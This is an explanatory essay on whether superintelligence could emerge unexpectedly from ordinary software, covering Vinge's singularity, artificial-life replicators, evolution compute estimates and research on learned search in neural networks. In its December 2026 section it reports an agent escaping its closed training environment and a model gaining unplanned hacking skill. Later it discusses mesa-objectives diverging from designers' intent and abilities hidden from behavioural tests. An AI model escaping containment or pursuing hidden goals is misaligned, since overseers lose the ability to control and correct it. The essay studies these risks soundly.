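# Could a superintelligent machine mind emerge unexpectedly from ordinary software, and how could people survive it?

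## What does the idea say, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence would emerge unplanned if software written for an ordinary purpose turned out to be generally intelligent and soon afterwards became far more capable than the people who made it. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a much-quoted early statement of this idea. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in the magazine Whole Earth Review that winter. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

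He listed four ways this could happen. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

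Every route except the biological one depends on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge got his date mostly by extending that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that it might never come. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day could have been too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that progress in hardware might then level off and no computer system would ever wake up.

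Vinge based his expectation of a sharp break on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. People can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests faster still would be ahead of people roughly as people are ahead of other animals, and it could use its speed to design successors. The mathematician I. J. Good had named this feedback loop the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge doubted that bans or confinement would stop the process, and looked to amplifying human intelligence for further options.

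Vinge wrote that "the precipitating event will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If networked computers had spread into everyday objects, it might seem as if human artefacts as a whole had suddenly woken. He thought the world could be unrecognisable a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

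The idea appeared in fiction first. SF Encyclopedia's *AI* lists Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), in which linking all the computers in the universe produces something alarmingly greater than their sum, and Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), in which the same happens with the world's telephone network. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, operators keep extending a computer to handle more tasks, and one day it wakes up as a character called Mike.

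Popular writing has since applied the idea to more familiar software. In Gizmodo's *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge*, Annalee Newitz proposed that a machine mind might emerge from spam filters, film recommendations, web search or automated trading. Newitz reasoned that a good spam filter or recommendation engine has to model what people want and how they deceive one another, which is a large part of human thinking. But Newitz didn't explain how better film recommendations would lead to general ability, so the suggestion is hard to assess.

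### General intelligence, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. To measure AGI, the paper proposes dividing cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then see where the system's score falls among the human scores for each faculty. A system above the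 median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in every faculty. A system with a serious weakness in even one would probably be unable to do some things that most people can.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different standard, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It weights ten components of cognition equally so that a system cannot make up for narrowness by excelling in one field. By that measure, the systems of late 2025 were narrower overall than an educated person but far better at some specific tasks.

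Some researchers reject the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general either, so comparison with people cannot measure generality. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities do not all arrive together, so no single point marks the achievement of AGI, and that policymakers should watch for particular dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system that emerged unexpectedly could therefore threaten national security even if it could not fold clothes or drive a car and so failed many tests of generality.

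Superintelligence means a system far better than people, and than large organisations of people, at nearly all mental tasks. The comparison with organisations follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It sets a high bar, since a research institute already solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

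The singularity is Vinge's word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older predictions stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word earlier, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, but apparently for the acceleration of ordinary technology, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, such as for a point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that steady exponential growth never produces such a point, and that people now apply the word to almost any very rapid advance in AI.

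### Programs, networks, models and agents

Engineers can build a spam filter in two ways. In the older way, a programmer writes each rule by hand, such as "if a message contains this phrase and comes from an unknown sender, move it to the junk folder." Other people can read these rules. The program may still surprise its author, because thousands of rules can interact in ways no one anticipated. But it gains no new rules unless a person adds them or writes code that does.

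The newer way is to train a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. The engineers feed in a message that people have already labelled, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the network sorts mail well. The engineers chose the examples, the measure of error and the size of the network, but they did not write the sorting method that resulted and cannot simply read it off the parameters.

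A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training lowers the average error over a very large body of text. Developers often convert this average into a measure called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the average error is the same as if the model had given each actual next word a probability of 1/8. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

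An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Most current agents run a language model in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, such as searching the web or running code. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats. Some agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents.

### Three routes to an unplanned mind

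The first possibility is that general intelligence might appear in hand-written programs or a network of them, as in Clarke's telephone exchange or the idea of an internet that becomes conscious. Nobody builds intelligence into such a system, so any that appeared would come from its size, speed and number of connections.

A superintelligent mind could also emerge unexpectedly from a single trained system. Training rewards a network for performing well but doesn't specify how, so the network could acquire abilities its makers never aimed for. Vinge's 1993 description of researchers adjusting parameters fits this surprisingly well, although he may not have had neural networks in mind.

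The remaining possibility is a network of agents that has general ability even though none of its members does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They observe that most methods for making AI safe assume one powerful system, built by one institution that can test it. Their idea descends from Vinge's awakened network and, like his, can include people. The agents might hire human experts for narrow jobs while collectively setting the objectives themselves.

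Vinge's other two routes, closer human-computer interfaces and improved brains, start from people rather than software. Some newer lists leave them out. Genewein and colleagues name four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, all based on machines: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. Unlike Vinge, however, they take the arrival of AGI as given.

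### What "unexpected" can mean

An ability may be unexpected because nobody intended it, nobody predicted it, or nobody has noticed it. These can occur separately. Makers may intend an ability but fail to predict when it will appear or how strong it will be, as when a laboratory sets out to build AGI and succeeds five years early. A company whose text predictor turns out to write good computer code never intended that ability, and may discover it on the first day of testing or only after a million customers have the product.

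Vinge's essay includes all of these, though he did not separate them. The researchers tweaking parameters already had earlier models and knew what they were trying to build, so they are surprised by when they succeed. No one intended the artefacts to wake, as they suddenly do. Vinge also described a slow merging of people with computers and networks, and wrote that most of the people developing it did not recognise it for what it was.

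Failure to notice is a particular worry with agents. According to Tomašev and colleagues, people may not recognise a patchwork AGI at once, because it has no clear moment of arrival and there is no single system to examine. This is arguably the most serious kind of surprise, because people can study, restrict or delete an unplanned ability only if they know it exists.

### Capability and consciousness

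Stories about machines that wake up combine the question of what a machine can do with the question of whether it is conscious. According to the SF Encyclopedia, most science-fiction writers would call a machine an AI only if it were self-aware. Researchers who try to measure AGI mostly leave awareness out. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system accomplishes rather than how, and *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) cites the success of language models that do not learn as people do as a sign that AGI need not copy the brain's processes. The danger from an unplanned superintelligence depends on what it can do. A program that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness would matter a great deal for the separate question of how people ought to treat such a system.

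### The position in December 2026

The leading developers now pursue general intelligence on purpose. Genewein and colleagues write that in a decade it has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. They list recent achievements of AI, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that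 each step up require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they favour perplexity as the common measure but did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check it. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

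An accident could therefore also be an unplanned jump in ability within a planned project. Something like this happened on a small scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the company Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in its scores on many tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security tasks, and its skill at breaking into software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. The institute called it a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The skill was thus a by-product but not a complete surprise, and Anthropic noticed it in time to limit the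 release to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own software first.

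## Could hand-written programs or the internet become intelligent by themselves?

A payroll program that has run every month for twenty years is no closer to general intelligence than when it was written, because running it doesn't change its instructions. To drift towards intelligence, a program would need a process that made altered versions of it, kept the more capable ones and built the next versions from those. A payroll program has no such process, and computers copy it exactly. If a memory fault flips a bit, the usual result is a wrong payslip, a crash or no effect, and someone reinstalls the original. Even a slightly more capable version would have no advantage, because nobody would be looking for it.

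The same goes for a spam filter made of hand-written rules, because any surprises its rules produce don't build on one another. A filter that learns from examples is different, because training is a powerful selection process. But it selects only for skill at sorting mail, and whether such training can produce anything more general is a separate question.

### The odds of a working program by chance

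Without selection, an intelligent program could arise only by luck. A byte can take 256 values, so the chance that 64 random bytes form one particular program is 256⁻⁶⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

This figure greatly overstates the difficulty, because many different programs may do the same job, and only a few of the bytes may matter. If only four of the 64 bytes matter, a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting them right, and a fast computer can make that many guesses in minutes.

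Selection helps even more. Suppose a procedure guesses one byte at a time and keeps each byte once it is right. Each byte takes 256 guesses on average, so the program takes about 64 × 256 = 16,384 guesses instead of 10¹⁵⁴. But this works only if a partly correct program does better than a completely wrong one. If the program does nothing useful until the last byte is in place, there is no partial progress to select and the odds are as bad as before. Much of the disagreement about evolving intelligence is over whether it can be reached through small improvements that are each useful.

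### Tierra

Some researchers have deliberately built variation and selection into software. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, described a famous attempt called Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He started with an 80-instruction program that he wrote by hand and whose only function was to copy itself.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes placing one copy of his self-copying program in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The program and its descendants took turns on the processor. When they had filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the "reaper" began to delete them, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. The system also introduced copying mistakes, about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs that copied themselves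 quickly and avoided the reaper left more descendants.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One arose when a single bit flipped in the original program, which found its own parts by searching for short marker patterns. The flip made the marker for the copying routine look like the marker for the program's end, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by running the routine in a neighbour's memory. Later, some programs evolved resistance to the parasites, and then parasites evolved that overcame it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

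After one run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The university's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original. Ray told the magazine he'd had no idea Tierra would produce so many types.

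Tierra is therefore a case of unplanned emergence in software. But every adaptation Ray described helped a program copy itself, since copying was all the system rewarded.

Ray also had to design a special computer to make it work. He considered ordinary machine code too "brittle" to evolve, because almost any random change breaks it. Many real processors use instructions 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, while Tierra had only 32 instructions. Tierra's programs also located code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, so code could still work after it had moved. Ray noted that computer viruses copy themselves but, fortunately, do not evolve.

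### Replicators from random code

Since Ray wrote the first replicator himself, Tierra doesn't show whether one could arise by itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested this in *Computational Life* (2024) by starting with programs made of random bytes and giving them no goal or score. They usually used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a tiny language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, and a program can overwrite its own code. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program, cut the result in half and returned the halves to the soup.

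In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, because copies compress much better than random bytes. One replicator copied itself into its partner backwards, which still worked because its code was a palindrome.

The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. To test whether replicators were already present among the random starting programs, they ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds, and replicators took over in three. When they planted a hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Replicators also took over in about half of the long runs without random mutation.

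Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that can detect a replicator directly, even if it dies out before it spreads. In a slightly different version of the language, they had to check an average of 5 million programs from an interacting soup to find one. They needed 29 million when they generated 64-byte strings at random, with no interaction, but only 94,000 when they also made useful byte values more common in those strings. Replicators therefore arise fairly easily by chance in this language, but the programs need to interact for a replicator to spread.

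These results show how misleading the figure of 10⁻¹⁵⁴ can be. If one random 64-byte string in 29 million can copy itself, then more than 10¹⁴⁶ different strings can. Most of their bytes make no difference. Knierim and colleagues mention a copying routine only four bytes long. A random 64-byte string has about a 1 in 70 million chance of containing a particular four-byte sequence, since the sequence could start in any of 61 places. The real odds of self-copying also depend on whether the program reads and writes in the right places, and on how many other short routines would work.

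Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was longer, at 60 bytes, though a variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. Both spread readily when planted in a soup, but no replicator arose from random code, even after billions of executions. The chance of getting a particular 25-byte string at random is about 10⁻⁶⁰.

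Replicators have also emerged in more ordinary languages. The same researchers found them in 16-byte programs for the Z80, a real processor that they simulated in software. This suggests that real machine code is less brittle than Ray thought, at least for very short programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes earlier work by Koza, who found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

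### From copying to intelligence

Copying is a very small task. Nobody knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program would be, but nobody expects it to fit in four bytes. Each extra byte that has to be right makes a program 256 times less likely to appear at random. A program that needed 1,000 particular bytes would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸, so selection would have to produce nearly all of it.

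Selection for copying does not necessarily lead to intelligence, either. When every program in Tierra got the same processor time, short programs had the advantage because they had less to copy. Ray mentions fossil cells 3.6 billion years old, while nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so living things copied themselves for more than 2.6 billion years before any of them had a nerve cell.

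In artificial life research, open-endedness is a system's ability to keep producing new and more complex things indefinitely. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "long sought but rarely instantiated".

Researchers can get closer to intelligence if they reward it directly. Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) quotes a report in Science about a program that evolved learning algorithms. It began with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations, tested them on simple tasks such as telling cats from trucks, and made new versions of the best performers. It rediscovered several standard techniques, including neural networks, although its results were simple by the standards of the time. People had written the test and chosen what counted as success, which a payroll department doesn't do for its software.

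### How much computation did evolution use?

Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, so several researchers have tried to estimate how much computation this took. They count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

Ajeya Cotra included such an estimate, which she called the "evolution anchor", in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, defines it as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere quotes her reasoning in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022). Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years. *What Happened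 With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives 10⁴⁵, but this does not match her calculation.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They estimated that all living insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, and considered how much arithmetic it would take to simulate each neuron. They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end looks like a mistake, because even the neuron model they mention that needs the least computation gives a total of about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure.

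Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates an upper limit by calculating how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or brain. The results were slightly below Cotra's, though Ahuja and Schmidt describe the draft as unpolished.

For comparison, Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest estimated training run of any AI model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so the true record may be higher.

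| Estimate | Total FLOP | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's training | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limits | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 20 to 60 trillion times |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | about 100 trillion times |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10²⁴ times |

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training run would reach Cotra's figure in about 22 years.

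None of these totals includes the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. Evolution tested brains in real bodies and surroundings, but a computer would have to simulate some substitute for them. Ahuja and Schmidt list estimates of 10⁴⁵ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth by one method and 10⁶⁰ for simulating it molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much detail would be necessary. They think a simpler environment, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature.

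Evolution was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that a deliberate search might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they have no good way to tell which. Today's AI models suggest that the savings can be very large, since they can prove theorems and find security flaws after roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of training. However, they learned from text that people wrote, which gave them much that evolution had to produce from nothing.

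The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about it would live on one of the lucky planets. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that how much this matters depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. On some answers, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, although the evidence rules out many particular explanations of why it would be.

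All these figures estimate how much selection it might take to produce a mind. Ordinary software undergoes almost no selection, so the enormous amount of computing in the world's offices and data centres does not bring a mind any closer unless something uses it to select more capable programs.

### Could the internet wake up?

Software does evolve in one sense. E. A. Lee argues in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, that programmers have less control over their designs than they think. They copy, combine and alter existing code, and the programs that people find useful earn money and spread. Lee compares this to an old remark that the sea, in a way, designs the fishing boats in Brittany, because builders only copy boats that come back.

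This is a good objection to the claim that nothing selects among ordinary programs. But in Lee's account, people make most of the changes and do most of the selecting, and they select programs that are useful for a particular job. Such a process could conceivably lead to general intelligence, but programmers would be involved at every step.

The idea that the internet might become intelligent starts from the same mixture of people and programs. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* admits that a random collection of parts seems no more likely to become intelligent than a box of bicycle parts is to assemble itself. But many of the internet's programs actively search for patterns in data and exchange results with one another, and people's choices constantly influence what they do. The article suggests that something like a strong AI might emerge from this, perhaps in a fraction of a second,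 but adds that nobody knows.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, proposed a way for the web to learn. In his "global brain", links between web pages would act like connections between neurons. Software would strengthen the links that people often follow and weaken the rest, much as a brain strengthens the connections it uses. People would do some of the system's thinking. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel relied less on spontaneous change. In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), he expected purpose-built AI programs to form the core of an intelligent network.

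Nick Bostrom gave a more plausible version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Over many years, people improve search engines, data formats, software agents and the rules by which programs communicate. Each improvement has its own purpose, but eventually the network lacks only one part that a superintelligence needs, and somebody adds it. Bostrom said only that this was conceivable.

The usual reply is that connections alone do not select for anything. A link lets two programs exchange data, but it doesn't favour exchanges that make them more intelligent. A telephone network with ten times as many lines just carries more calls. Evolution and years of learning shaped the brain's connections, and the common comparison between the number of connections in the internet and in a brain leaves this out. Engineers do select among ways of running the internet, but they select for fast and reliable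 delivery, and would probably replace a router that started to behave unusually.

Heylighen's proposal does include selection, since people's choices strengthen some links over others, but it selects for pages that people want to visit next. Search engines and recommendation systems already learn from clicks similarly, and have become good at predicting them. If one of these systems became generally intelligent, it would be a trained system gaining an unplanned ability, not the internet becoming intelligent by itself.

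Bostrom's version also avoids the objection, because people select each part. Its weakness is assuming that parts built for unrelated jobs could form a mind with only one addition. Programs written by different teams often can't even exchange dates until someone writes code to convert the format. A language model could write that code, and a large group of AI agents could do much of the connecting, so either might be the missing part. But then most of the intelligence would probably come from the new part, and the old internet would mainly supply data and tools.

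Whether such a network would be conscious is a different question. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, and not on what the system computes. Supporters of the theory argue that an ordinary digital computer has almost none of this integration, whatever software it runs, and the same would presumably apply to a network of such computers. If the theory is right, the internet could become superintelligent without being conscious, but other researchers strongly dispute the theory.

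## How can a program trained for one task acquire abilities nobody planned?

Training adjusts a network's parameters in whatever way reduces its error on one task. Memorised answers and rough rules of thumb both reduce the error. Sometimes the easiest way to reduce it further is to learn a general procedure, which also works on problems that were not in the training data.

Addition is a small example. Text contains many sums, so a network trained to predict it will often have to complete something like "36 + 59 =". A network that has learned only that the answer has two digits may give each of the 90 two-digit numbers the same probability, for an error of −ln(1/90), or about 4.5. A network that can add might give the right answer a probability of 99%, for an error of about 0.01. Memorising answers would work too, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and most rarely appear in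 text. A method that works digit by digit needs only 100 single-digit sums and a way to carry.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimated that the answer was near 92, another determined that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. The signal for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year in which a journal volume appeared. Each kind of text that contains hidden sums makes this procedure more useful to learn, so a model can learn to date journal volumes even though nobody set out to build one that could.

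A more surprising by-product appeared in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. For example, after several English words with their French translations, it could translate the next word without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody had explicitly designed or trained such models to do it. A plausible reason is that many documents have patterns of their own, such as the layout of a list or an invented notation. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few lines makes fewer errors when predicting the rest.

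Developers now train language models much further than before, and the unplanned abilities that training produces have grown too. One example is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software.

### Mesa-optimisation

Some procedures are more worrying than addition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

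By this definition the training procedure is an optimiser, because it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the measure it is set up to improve the base objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the measure it uses to rank its options is the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is one that led to good results in training, and it could differ dangerously from what the programmers wanted.

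The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on how well the system performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Evolution produced both plants, which mostly follow fixed rules, and people, who can compare plans.

A network that plays tic-tac-toe has no need to search, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more useful in tasks with many different situations, and they illustrated this with a simple model. Training supplies a total amount of optimisation *P*, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. The task has *N* situations, and each needs a different strategy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that adds *x* bits of optimisation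 in whichever situation comes up. It divides the rest among fixed rules for all the situations, so each situation gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and that a search procedure worth 10 bits costs 500. If there are 10 situations, fixed rules alone provide 100 bits for each, while the version with search provides only 60. If there are 100 situations, fixed rules provide 10 bits and the version with search provides 15. Search is better whenever there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

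Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and search can be simple. A program that can find its way through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a training procedure with a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. Learning to predict people might also produce a general ability, because people often plan. A network that predicts what they write might need something like planning of its own, which it could then use for other tasks.

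Other conditions make learned search less likely. If training penalises slow computation, it favours rules worked out in advance over search. Search may also be hard to reach by small improvements, because much of the procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. The programs in the last section faced the same obstacle to evolving by selection.

### Learned search in small networks

Hubinger and colleagues offered a theory without examples, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser. Researchers have since found several networks that are at least close to being one.

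Von Oswald and colleagues studied small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the input. In the simplest experiments, the researchers generated sequences of vectors in which each vector *s* came from multiplying the one before it by a hidden matrix. They trained the networks only to predict the next vector. To do this well, a network has to estimate the matrix from the part of the sequence it has seen. A standard method is to look for the matrix Φ that minimises the total error on the earlier steps,

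*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₜ‖²,

by starting with a guess and repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces *L* fastest. This is gradient descent, which is also how engineers train networks.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer could carry out one step of gradient descent. When they trained such a layer, it did almost exactly that. In full transformers with three and seven layers, the error fell with sequence length in nearly the same way as it did for three and seven steps of a related algorithm. The networks could also fit a linear rule to pairs of examples, which they had not been trained to do, and did better with more examples. The researchers thus reproduced a small version of GPT-3's in-context learning and could largely explain it. But these networks only search for a good fit to some data and don't plan actions.

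Chess is a better test of planning. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a plain network could probably play chess well only by learning something like a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The program normally combines the network with a hand-written search, but the researchers studied the network alone. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, without trying any moves out.

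The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They then looked inside the network for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they created a slightly altered position, for example by adding a piece. They took the network's internal values for one square in the altered position and copied them into its processing of the original. For most squares, this had little effect on the network's choice of first move. For the square where the later move would land, the effect was typically equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A simple program could also predict the later move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from those of an untrained network.

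This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in hard puzzles. It doesn't show that the network compares several lines of play, which is what search usually means. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

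The network doesn't always follow its own look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Tests of a network's normal behaviour can therefore miss abilities it has.

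The Leela network also learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen with the help of a hand-written search, so its training data already contained the results of planning. A program that learned to plan by accident would lack this advantage.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network without this advantage. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, and so can get stuck. It learned by trial and error from rewards, and its makers gave it no planning procedure or description of what each move would do.

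The researchers found that part of the network's memory works like a set of maps, one or more for each direction. A high value on a square means a box on that square will later move in the map's direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last steps, so that another path can take over. Erasing the values in the 59 maps that hold paths reduced the share of puzzles solved by about 58 percentage points, while erasing the 37 other parts reduced it by about 11. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of mechanism.

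Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act towards goals exist. This seems reasonable, although the network lacks the clearly separate objective in Hubinger's definition. The same values represent both the path and how good it is. They also differ slightly from the reward used in training, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The network has no record of a path's length, and generally takes short paths because these connect first.

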